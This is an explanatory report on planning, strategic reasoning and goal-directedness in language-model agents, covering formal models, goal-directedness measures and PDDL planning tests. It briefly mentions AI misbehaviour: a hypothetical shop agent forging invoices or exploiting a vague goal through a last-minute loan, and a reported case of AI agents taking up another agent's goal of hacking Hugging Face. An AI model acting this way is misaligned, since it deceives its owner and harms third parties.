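# Long-term planning, strategic reasoning and goal-directedness in AI agents

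## The three abilities and the agents that are tested for them

An artificial-intelligence (AI) agent needs long-term planning, strategic reasoning and goal-directedness to keep up a course of action for weeks or months. Planning is finding actions whose benefits come much later. Strategic reasoning is choosing actions based on what other agents want, know and will do in response. Goal-directedness is how fully an agent uses its abilities to pursue the goal someone set it, and whether it keeps doing so. Much current research on these abilities concerns language-model agents, which engineers build around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In principle, any of the three abilities can fail while the other two work. The failures tend to look alike from outside because each produces a poor result.

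### The agent and its loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes part of an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model reads a description of the situation and chooses an action, such as searching the web, running a command or sending an email. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, then the model reads the longer text and chooses again. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a January 2026 account of the company's agent for software work, describes this loop as the core of the system, the part that manages interactions between the user, the model and the tools.

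The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, feeds it results and manages its memory. Usage is still unsettled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reports that even practitioners confuse "harness" with its near-synonym "scaffold", and OpenAI's post uses "agent" and "harness" for much the same thing. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, reserves "agent" for the model with its prompts and calls everything else the harness. Here, "agent" means the model and harness together, because they act together. The survey repeatedly finds that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so a score always reflects the harness as well as the model.

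Everything the model considers at a given step has to fit in its context window, whose size is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When a long run overflows the window, the harness must drop or condense some of the text. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, Codex replaces the full conversation history with a shorter substitute. A harness can also give the agent a scratchpad for notes, which remain available after older text drops out of the window.

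The trajectory is the full record of a run, including every step and result, and is distinct from the outcome. In an example from Anthropic's engineering guidance, a flight-booking agent may end its trajectory by announcing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

### A shop, a rival and a year

Suppose the owner of a small clothes shop puts such an agent in charge of it on 1 January. The agent gets some cash, some stock and one instruction, which is to have as much money as possible in the bank on 31 December. Every morning the harness shows the agent yesterday's sales, the bank balance and the new emails. The agent can set prices, order goods and write to suppliers and customers. A rival across the street sells much the same clothes and sets its own prices.

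The year is long in several senses that people easily confuse. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions needed to complete it, a model's context length as the amount of text it can attend to in one pass, and long-term memory as whether information available now will still be available at a later step or session. Horizon is a property of the task, context length of the model, and memory of the whole system, and each can vary independently. The shop needs thousands of actions whoever runs it, but a harness can manage with a short context window if it summarises each week and discards the rest. A model with an enormous window has effectively no long-term memory if it starts every morning with an empty context. An assistant that remembers its user's favourite airline has long-term memory even if it never faces a long task.

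"Horizon" here means the number of steps, or the amount of time, between an action and the consequences that decide its worth. This is a better measure of planning than the total number of steps in a task. Sticking price labels on ten thousand shirts takes ten thousand steps, but each label is right or wrong as soon as it goes on. The research organisation METR uses "time horizon" differently, as a score for an AI system. The score is the length of task, measured by the time skilled humans take to do it, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

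Memory failures can look like bad planning. Even when the whole history fits in the context window, models use information in the middle less reliably than information near the beginning or end. Once the harness starts summarising the history, a summary may omit something the agent needs later, such as a supplier's promise in March of a discount on autumn orders. An agent that pays full price in September because an April summary omitted the promise may still have planned well with the information it had. Notes that an agent carries from one task to the next can also become outdated or interfere with one another.

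### What each ability does for the shop

A shop sells winter coats in November and December, and its supplier needs eight weeks, so it has to order them in early September, when the same cash could buy T-shirts that would sell by the weekend. The coats add nothing to September's sales. An agent capable of long-term planning orders them anyway, because it works out what it has to do now to be ready for later weeks. It doesn't need to write out a plan for the year. According to a survey by Chen and colleagues, some agents commit to a complete plan at the start, others plan one step, look at the result and plan again, and a few keep several possible plans open and search among them. In their view, the choice among these approaches depends mostly on how predictable the agent's surroundings are.

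Carrying out a plan is separate from making one. An agent that writes "order 200 coats on 3 September" in its scratchpad and then orders 20 has made a good plan but carried it out badly.

In November the agent considers cutting the price of its coats by a fifth. If the rival across the street keeps its price, customers switch to the agent's shop and the cut pays. If the rival matches the cut the same afternoon, both shops sell about as many coats as before and earn less on each. The agent can't tell from its own shop's books which will happen, because that depends on the rival's costs, how much stock the rival needs to clear, and what it expects the agent to do next. Working through those things is strategic reasoning.

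Goal-directedness is harder to see because it concerns how an agent uses its other abilities. In January the agent compares three suppliers before each order. By August it still compares them correctly when the owner asks, but otherwise it reorders from the first supplier on the list and spends its steps writing charming replies to customers. This kind of gradual departure is called goal drift. An agent can also fall short from the first day by never putting in as much effort as it could.

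Each row of the table takes one ability away and leaves the other two intact.

| Missing | What the agent still does well | How the shop fails |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning | Anticipates the rival's prices; works for profit every day | It wins the September price contest on T-shirts and has no coats in November |
| Strategic reasoning | Orders the coats in time; never loses sight of the bank balance | It cuts prices as if the rival's were fixed; the rival matches every cut, and the profit on the coats disappears |
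| Goal-directedness | Can work out the order date and the rival's likely answer, and does so on request | It lets the order date pass while it polishes its emails |

All three shops end the year with too little money, and the final balance does not show why. Finding the cause requires the trajectory or, better, separate tests. Some tasks require almost only one ability. A good sealed bid in a one-round auction depends on what the other bidders will offer, but there are no later moves to plan. Packing a lorry for a route with thirty stops takes planning and involves no opponent. Most real tasks require both planning and strategic reasoning, in varying proportions. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates new card games for testing language models, measures two separate properties of a game: how much a good move depends on later play, and how much it depends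 on who the opponent is.

The owner wants a sustained strategy, meaning an overall course of action that the agent keeps up through the year and revises when necessary. This draws on all three abilities and on execution.

### "Strategic" in the narrow sense

This report uses "strategic" in the sense it has in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. That sense is narrower than in business, where the word can describe any large plan or important matter. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, define strategic reasoning as choosing the best course of action by predicting and adapting to what others do. They borrow a scale from behavioural economics whose lowest level is "completely non-strategic", meaning that the player ignores everyone else. A shopkeeper at that level might price every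 coat at cost plus 30%. One level up, the shopkeeper picks the best price against a rival who prices that way. At the next level, the shopkeeper picks the best price against a rival who has already made that calculation. By this standard, even an elaborate twelve-month plan is not strategic if it ignores the choices rivals make. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026), which presents a training method for models that play games against others, also calls the reasoning of a single agent on its own non-strategic.

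Sources agree less on what strategic reasoning includes. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of multi-agent tests for models that handle images as well as text, defines it as the ability to infer other agents' hidden beliefs, desires and intentions, and measures it by how often a model correctly predicts their next actions. That covers only half of the shop's problem, because an agent could correctly predict that the rival will match its price and still choose badly by cutting the price anyway. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) separates theory of mind (modelling the other agents), strategic decision-making (responding based on that model) and strategic learning (adapting as experience with them builds up). This report counts the response as part of strategic reasoning, so accurate prediction alone is evidence of only one part of it.

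### Can do and tends to do

Planning and strategic reasoning are abilities, so tests of them measure what an agent can do. Goal-directedness is partly a propensity, meaning what the agent tends to do with its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They object to earlier work that inferred goal-directedness from task performance, which arguably reflects capability more. In one of their tasks, an agent must build the highest tower it can from two blocks, and can measure the blocks only with a noisy instrument. An agent that is poor at measuring will sometimes choose the wrong blocks, but it still counts as fully goal-directed if it measured as well as it could. An agent that is better at measuring but took only one careless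 reading would count as less goal-directed, even if its tower were higher.

Keeping to a goal is only partly a propensity, because it also takes some ability. If a summary leaves out the owner's instruction, the agent may stop pursuing the goal even though it was still inclined to follow it. A clean measurement of the propensity has to rule out such causes, which is difficult over a run of several months.

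More goal-directedness is not always better. Everitt and colleagues note that it should have limits under many ethical principles, because ends do not justify all means. For example, a shop agent that forged invoices to raise the December balance would be using more of its abilities for the goal than the owner intended.

### Where the distinction comes from

Philosophers and AI researchers had begun to divide agency into separate abilities like these before anyone could put a language model in charge of a shop. Their lists of abilities differ, mainly in where they place planning.

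*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), a report on the risks of artificial general intelligence, defines goal-directedness as applying six abilities, one of which is planning. Self-awareness is understanding that one is part of the world and affects it. Planning is considering many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones, and consequentialism is choosing among them by the value of their outcomes. Scale is sensitivity to effects that are distant in space or time, so the long horizon in long-term planning belongs partly to scale. Coherence means that the whole system works towards the one plan it judges best, and flexibility means that it adapts the plan as circumstances change. Ngo treats each ability as a spectrum and expects some AIs to score very high on some abilities and very low on others. Ngo also remarks that a highly intelligent agent may be able to make sophisticated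 plans without always applying that ability. Everitt and colleagues later set out to measure a similar gap between having an ability and using it.

Ngo's account of goal-directedness also differs in that it concerns the goals a system itself has, rather than the objectives for which designers build or select it. If an agent's owner asked it to make money and it spent the year tenaciously collecting antique buttons, it could be highly goal-directed by Ngo's criteria. It would score low by the definition used here, because it didn't pursue the goal its owner gave it.

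A flatter list came from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, who decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between;
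- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it for a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time to achieve a goal, or to make predictions over a long time horizon.

The 2023 definitions treat planning and goal-directedness separately, though the definition of planning also mentions a goal. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, keeps the same four characteristics but describes long-term planning as reasoning about how to approach a problem, constructing a plan and executing it step by step. This description adds execution and no longer mentions a time horizon. An agent that correctly predicts in July what will be needed in December, but then makes a mistake when ordering it, would get credit for planning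 under the 2023 definition and perhaps none under the later one.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, which first appeared in 2024, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) names five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). The definition of planning comes from Chan and colleagues. Even minimal planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which means the system has learned to pursue some things because they make other things possible later. Dung holds that a system with no goal-directedness at all cannot plan, since it would have nothing to plan for. But a system can be goal-directed without planning, as a bacterium is when it avoids noxious substances. If a system has at least minimal goal-directedness, it could in principle score high on planning and low on, for example, autonomy or efficacy.

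Dung's higher grade of goal-directedness is closer to planning. Dung contrasts habitual control, in which a system has learned which actions tend to work in which situations, with goal-directed control, in which the system represents outcomes and their value and calculates which action leads to the best one. A shop agent under habitual control keeps ordering sun hats in October because they sold well in June. To stop, it has to consider what the hats it orders will sell for, which already takes a little planning. Dung's proposed behavioural check for long-term planning ability has a related weakness, since it looks for a system that consistently and effectively pursues its long-run goals at the expense of lesser short-term ones. A system that passes has shown both planning and goal-directedness, but one that fails may lack either, which is why Everitt and colleagues first estimate capabilities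 on separate subtasks.

Some accounts do not list planning separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, characterise AI agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Strategic reasoning is not on any of these lists. In Ngo's account, other agents matter mainly during training, where adversaries would force a system to adapt its plans. The omission makes sense given what these accounts are meant to explain, since a system can have goals and make plans without other agents around. The idea of strategic reasoning comes from game theory, where the value of a price cut depends on how a rival shop responds.

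## Formal accounts of planning, strategic reasoning and goal-directedness

Planning and strategic reasoning each have a standard mathematical form that is decades old, but goal-directedness does not. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several measures of goal-directedness that draw on an idea the philosopher Daniel Dennett published in 1971. Two critics argue that no such measure can be objective.

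### Planning

Textbooks usually describe a planning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For the clothes shop, it would include the date, the cash, the stock of each item and any orders on their way. In each state the agent chooses an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state given that state and action. The problem also needs either a goal, meaning a set of states the agent should reach, or a reward for each step. The sum of the rewards is called the return.

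"Markov" means that the transition rule can make the next state depend only on the current state and action. Coats ordered in September arrive in November, so the state has to include outstanding orders to meet this condition.

The worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the worth of the situation it leads to, assuming the agent goes on to choose well:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

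Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $P$ is the transition rule. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values give later rewards less weight. At $\gamma = 1$, later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

Suppose some stock costs 100 now and earns 60 in each of the next three months. An agent that looks one month ahead expects a loss of 40 and doesn't buy, while one that looks three months ahead expects a gain of 80 if it doesn't discount later earnings. An agent that considers all three months can also refuse because it gives later money little weight. The purchase is worth about 46 with a monthly discount factor of 0.9, but about −8 with a factor of 0.7. An observer who sees only that the agent didn't buy can't tell whether it has a short planning horizon or discounts heavily.

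Usually the agent can't see the whole state. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse in a corridor with cheese at one end. The mouse doesn't know where it or the cheese is, but at each step it can smell which direction the cheese is in. This is a partially observable MDP. A good policy must now depend on the history of observations and actions, or on a summary of that history, such as a probability for each possible state. A language-model agent whose harness condenses old text is also planning from a summary. Some actions become worthwhile only for the information they bring, such as a trial order of five coats in a new style.

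A plan is valid if each step is possible when the agent reaches it and the goal is met after the last step. It is optimal if no other plan does better. If the goal is to have 200 coats in the shop by 1 November, it is valid to order them in early September from the usual supplier, or on 25 October from a supplier who charges double and delivers in three days. Checking that a plan is valid takes one pass through its steps. Showing that it is optimal requires comparing it with every alternative or proving that none can beat it. When outcomes depend on chance, a fixed list of steps may succeed only some of the time, and the agent needs a policy that also covers the other states it could reach, such as when a delivery is late.

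Search can require a lot of computation because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With $b$ options at each step, there are $b^d$ sequences of $d$ steps. Four options a month make 64 sequences over three months and nearly 17 million over a year. Many of those sequences pass through the same states, so dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and computes the best action only once for each state at each step. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the number of states can itself be enormous. Twenty products with ten possible stock levels each make $10^{20}$ combinations, and tracking cash adds more. Partial observation further increases the computation because the search must also branch on everything the agent might observe.

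Planners therefore stop searching early and estimate the value of the positions they reach. An agent that stops after one month and counts the remaining stock as worthless rejects the purchase. If it instead correctly values the next two months' sales at 120, it calculates −40 + 120 = 80 and buys. A good estimate can therefore substitute for a deep search, and an agent that handles a long horizon well may have done very little searching.

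### Strategic reasoning

A game involves more than one decision-maker. In its simplest form, it consists of the players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions.

Say a coat costs the shop 25 and sells for 50, and the shop sells ten a day, for a profit of 250. If the agent cuts the price to 40 and the rival stays at 50, the shop sells 18 coats and earns 270. If the rival matches the cut, the shop sells 11 and earns 165. The horizon is one day in every case, but the best price depends on how the rival responds. If the agent thinks the rival will match with probability $p$, a cut earns $270 - 105p$ on average, which beats 250 only when $p$ is below about 19%.

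A best response is the policy that does best against a given policy of the other players. Cutting the price is the best response to a rival that never changes its price, and keeping the price is the best response to a rival that copies whatever the shop does. To work out which kind of rival it faces, the agent must consider the rival's payoffs. Suppose the rival's coats cost it 32 each, and whichever shop stays at 50 while the other cuts its price sells only four coats a day. Each cell of the table gives the shop's profit, then the rival's.

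| | Rival stays at 50 | Rival cuts to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop stays at 50 | 250, 180 | 100, 144 |
| Shop cuts to 40 | 270, 72 | 165, 88 |

An equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. If both shops print their price lists the night before, neither can react to the other. The shop then earns more by cutting its prices, whether the rival keeps its prices (270 against 250) or cuts them (165 against 100). A rival that expects the cut also earns more by cutting (88 against 72). The only equilibrium is for both to cut, although both would earn more if neither did.

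Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but the rival now sees the shop's price in the morning before setting its own for the day. If the shop cuts its price, the rival matches the cut, because it then earns 88 rather than 72. If the shop doesn't cut, neither does the rival, because it then earns 180 rather than 144. An agent that works this out keeps the shop's price at 50 and earns 250.

Level-k reasoning, the scale Kader and Lee borrowed from behavioural economics, doesn't assume, as equilibrium does, that all players have followed the reasoning to its end. A level-0 player doesn't reason strategically. At higher levels, a level-k player gives the best response to a player at level k − 1, so k counts the rounds of reasoning about what the other player expects. If a level-0 player in the night-before version keeps its price, a level-1 rival expects the shop to stay at 50 and stays there too.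 A level-2 rival expects a level-1 shop, which would cut its price, so the rival cuts too.

Reasoning more levels ahead doesn't always bring a better result. In one guessing game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50 and each higher level responds to the one below, level-1 players say 33, level-2 players say 22 and level-3 players say 15. The equilibrium is 0, but an agent that answers 0 against level-1 and level-2 players loses. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) cites evidence that people don't nest such reasoning more than two or three levels deep. An agent playing against people therefore needs to estimate how far they reason, as well as calculate a best response.

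### The intentional stance

Planning theorists and game theorists take the payoffs as known and ask what the agent should do. Researchers who study goal-directedness often start from the agent's behaviour instead and assess how well some goal accounts for it.

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a person playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would trace the effects of electrical inputs through the machine, which would work in principle but take a hopeless amount of labour. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions, but the best chess programs were already too complicated for that, even for their designers. The player's best hope was to take the intentional stance, which means crediting the system with information and goals and expecting it to do whatever makes sense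 in light of them. In chess, the player would look for the most rational move, given the rules and the aim of winning.

In 1971 Dennett held that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, and that the choice of stance is pragmatic. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but that an observer can discern it only by adopting this predictive strategy and confirm it only by seeing how well the strategy works.

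The strategy is easy to apply too widely. One can say that a thermostat wants the room at 65 degrees and believes it is colder, but this adds little to a description of the switch. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter condition. He points out that an animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and that physiology is unlikely to reveal a feature that all these behaviours share and others lack. Attributing a goal to the animal is useful because it unites these behaviours. A thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so it has no such variety of behaviour for a goal to unite.

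An agent running a shop passes Bennett's test more easily than a thermostat does, because emailing a supplier and marking down sun hats have little in common except their effect on the bank balance. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the stance increasingly useful for AI agents, and gives the example of an operator who asks what an agent was trying to do when it booked the wrong flight. The paper also answers the old objection that only the human operator has goals, not the software. According to the paper, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face in July 2026, and that goal came from another AI agent rather than a human. The paper says that a precise mathematical definition of a goal is still needed.

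### Turning the stance into a number

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent has a goal and mostly does what serves it best. The observer computes how probable the observed behaviour is under a weighted mixture of devices, $M_d$, and under a weighted mixture of agents, $M_g$. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

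$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The experiments used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent heads for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The method classified a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, and did the same for one that followed the walls. It classified a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, at odds of roughly 940 to 1. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the method still classified it as an agent because the difficulty of reaching the balloon outweighed the detour.

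One triangle headed for a balloon but turned towards a different one before it arrived. The agent description explained this path far better than the device description when agents in the observer's model could change goals, but the device description did better when they had a single fixed goal, so this measure can classify an agent whose goal drifts as having no goal.

A system can count as an agent here without doing any planning. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching future moves. The description "it wants to win" is much shorter than a mechanical description of the network, which would be mostly a long list of numbers.

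Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy looks like one that is good at something. They generate policies in several ways. One is to pick at random from all possible policies. Another is to invent a random reward function and take a near-optimal policy for it. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ is then a ratio of likelihoods, for example

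$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{near-optimal for a random reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random policy})}$$

In practice, they train a classifier to tell the groups apart. If the groups are equally large and the classifier gives an 80% chance that a policy came from the near-optimal group, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In artificial MDPs with ten states, the most predictive feature was whether the policy chose actions that left the agent in the same state, which near-optimal policies tended to avoid.

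A third way to generate policies uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero except in a few places. Xu and Rivera expect policies that do well on these to be far-sighted, since the agent may have to take many steps before it gets a substantial reward. A version of the score that compares sparse with ordinary rewards therefore measures planning as well as goal-directedness. An agent that was fully committed to its goal but could plan only a day ahead might score badly on it.

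### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues start from a specific candidate goal, written as a utility function $U$ that scores outcomes. For every level of success an agent could have at $U$, they take the policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible. The result is a family of policies that runs from the worst performer through pure chance to the best. They then find the member of the family that best predicts the real agent and measure how much better it predicts than a uniform random guess:

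$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}} \in \Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

In this formula for maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy, and $\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}$ is the family of maximum entropy policies for the utility function $U$. The sum runs over the agent's decisions $D$. For each decision, $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ is the information available to the agent, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the agent's behaviour under $\pi$. In an MDP, each policy in the family has a rationality parameter $\beta$. The policy is random when $\beta$ is zero, nearly always takes the best action when $\beta$ is high, and favours bad actions when $\beta$ is negative.

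Suppose the shop agent chooses each morning between two suppliers, one of them better, and picks the better one 90% of the time. The family contains a policy for every probability of choosing the better supplier, and the one that predicts this agent best has a probability of 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, its average score is

$$0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx -0.47$$

A coin toss scores $\log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} = -1$. The difference is about 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1. It would be 0.28 bits for an agent that picked the better supplier 80% of the time, and 0.92 for one that did so 99% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues work through the 80% case for a mouse choosing between left and right, and get 0.19 out of 0.69 because they use natural logarithms.

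They prove that rescaling the utility function leaves the score unchanged and that an agent always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. The score also adds up over decisions, so a hundred separate mornings like the one above total 53 bits. Raw scores therefore can't be used to compare a year-long task with a short one.

Another of their results is that if an agent's actions affect a later outcome only through some intermediate variable, the agent must look at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. For example, if an order in September can affect December's profit only through the number of coats in stock on 1 November, an observer will find at least as much evidence that the agent wants coats as that it wants profit. This makes measurement easier, because the observer needn't wait until December. But it also means that an agent that wants coats only as a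 way to make money can look as if it wants them for their own sake.

### Willingness and competence

Two agents can both pick the better supplier 90% of the time for different reasons. The first tries as hard as it can every morning, but the catalogues are confusing and it chooses wrongly one morning in ten. The second can always tell which supplier is better, but it checks only four mornings out of five and picks at random on the fifth, when it is right half the time. If their errors show no other pattern, the two agents have the same policy, and both score 0.53 bits. Everitt and colleagues' measure would give the first agent 1 and the second 0.8, but only because it begins with a separate estimate of what each agent can do.

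The other two measures have the same limitation because they also rely on the policy or a record of its behaviour. When MacDermott and colleagues added more and more random moves to an agent's behaviour in a small grid world, its score fell towards zero. The score alone could not show whether the agent had lost its goal or become confused.

Everitt and colleagues' objection to inferring goal-directedness from task performance applies only partly to MEG. An agent that picks the worse supplier every time gets the full 1 bit, because the goal predicts its choices perfectly, only in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such agents' scores a negative sign. Perfect performance can also earn a lower score when the goal is easy. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in their grid, the best policies scored lower for that goal because many more policies could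 now do well at it. A high MEG is evidence that the agent's success or failure at the goal is no accident, but it doesn't measure how much more the agent could have done.

### Is a goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from an agent's behaviour or from its internals. Much of their case consists of puzzles about the mouse example from MacDermott and colleagues.

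If a mouse's grid contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so a random walk is indistinguishable from an optimal search. The same is true if the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard worry that such a mouse would count as pursuing a goal it can do nothing about. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, avoids this result because when every action has the same utility, the family of policies shrinks to the random one and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this, but add that a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse has no such goal. MacDermott and colleagues say much the same about MEG, which they regard as a measure of evidence.

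The puzzle about detail is harder to solve. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese at all, or only an end to its hunger. It may or may not still want the cheese if it can't eat it until tomorrow. Experiments can rule out some of these possibilities, for instance by swapping the cheese for bread. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The proof assumes that the observer sees everything and can design new environments, and that the agent maximises utility optimally and generalises perfectly. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents, according to the paper, so in practice several candidate goals will usually fit an agent's behaviour.

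The choice of variables is also a problem, and MacDermott and colleagues themselves provide the strongest evidence for this criticism. If the set of utility functions is flexible enough, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. They also warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations.

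This problem affects some uses of the measures more than others. A researcher trying to discover an unfamiliar system's goal has unlimited candidates to consider, whereas the shop's owner has already chosen a goal and wants to know how well it predicts the agent's behaviour. That goal is still somewhat vague, since "as much money as possible in the bank on 31 December" doesn't rule out taking out a large loan on 30 December, but the owner can remove much of the vagueness by writing a better instruction.

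Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the other mouse expects in turn. A model with one decision-maker leaves this out, and the game-theoretic models that include it quickly become too large to solve. This is a serious practical limit on measuring goal-directedness in agents that deal with rivals, but it isn't an argument against goal-directedness being objective. Rajcic and Søgaard write that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence". Chess, for example, has a definite result under perfect play, although nobody has been able to compute it.

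To look for goals in a network's internals, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the raw weights could not tell which task a network had learned. They concede that this may be due to the kind of classifier they used. The result also doesn't rule out finding traces of a goal in a larger model's activations.

The critics' main argument rests on Dennett. If attributing a goal is just a useful way to predict a system, several attributions can be equally valid, and a measurement describes how well a model fits the system rather than a property of the system itself. But in 1981 Dennett thought that the success of this strategy was an objective matter. Observers who choose the same environment, variables and candidate goal will get the same number from MEG. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar reply, that a formal measure makes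 the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. A car's speed is also relative, since it depends on what one treats as standing still, but it isn't a matter of opinion. The critics do establish that a score means very little without a stated goal and stated variables. They don't reject the measures outright, but ask researchers to state their assumptions prominently and limit the methods to suitable settings.

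As an alternative, Rajcic and Søgaard propose looking for features such as persistence in agents' behavior in realistic simulations, without assuming any inner goal. This avoids some of the philosophical questions, but an observer still has to decide what the agent is supposed to be persisting in.

### A game with one player

Planning is the one-player case of a game. If a rival's policy is fixed and the agent knows it, the agent can treat the rival as part of the transition rule, and finding a best response is an ordinary planning problem. The problem is harder when the agent doesn't know the policy, or when the rival chooses its policy with the agent in mind.

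Suppose the rival takes some days to notice a price cut and then matches it for the rest of a 30-day month. The shop gains 20 a day until the rival reacts and loses 85 a day afterwards. The cut pays over the month only if the rival takes at least 25 days to react. An agent that considered only the first day would get this wrong, as would one that considered all 30 days but assumed the rival would never react.

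Neither calculation can start without a supplied goal. The pricing table supports a recommendation only because the owner wants profit. If the owner instead wanted to leave the rival with as little money as possible, the cut would be the better choice in both versions of the game, since it leaves the rival with at most 88 a day instead of at least 144. The measures of goal-directedness, in turn, depend on planning. To compute MEG for a task with many steps, the observer must first solve the planning problem by working out what an agent with the goal in question would do at each step. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this may be intractable in large environments, and their experiments used a grid of forty squares.

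## Tests of whether models can find a plan

Researchers can test planning more exactly than the other two abilities, because a program can check a plan without anyone judging how sensible it looks. In the standard test, a researcher describes a problem in a formal language, a language model writes a complete list of actions, and the program checks the list step by step. In 2023 models failed most such tests. By 2026 the best of them matched specialised planning programs on several hundred new tasks, though they still did badly on some kinds of problem.

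### How a planning test works

Most of these tests use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from the first competitions between planning programs in the late 1990s. A PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file lists the types of object, the facts that can be true of them and the available actions. The task file gives the particular objects, the facts that are true at the start and the goal.

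Suppose a truck has to bring coats from a warehouse to the clothes shop. One road joins the warehouse to a depot and another joins the depot to the shop, and the truck starts at the depot. The domain file could define driving like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
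```

The words with question marks are blanks to be filled in with particular trucks and places. The precondition requires the truck to be at the starting place and a road to join the two places. The effect adds the fact that the truck is at the new place and deletes the fact that it is at the old one. The file would define loading and unloading in the same way. The task file would contain the starting facts, such as `(at truck1 depot)`, and the goal, `(at coats shop)`. This is a very simple planning problem by the standards of a Markov decision process, because every action has one certain result and the planner knows the whole state.

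The shortest plan has five steps.

| Step | Action | Truck afterwards | Coats afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive from depot to warehouse | Warehouse | Warehouse |
| 2 | Load the coats | Warehouse | On the truck |
| 3 | Drive from warehouse to depot | Depot | On the truck |
| 4 | Drive from depot to shop | Shop | On the truck |
| 5 | Unload the coats | Shop | Shop |

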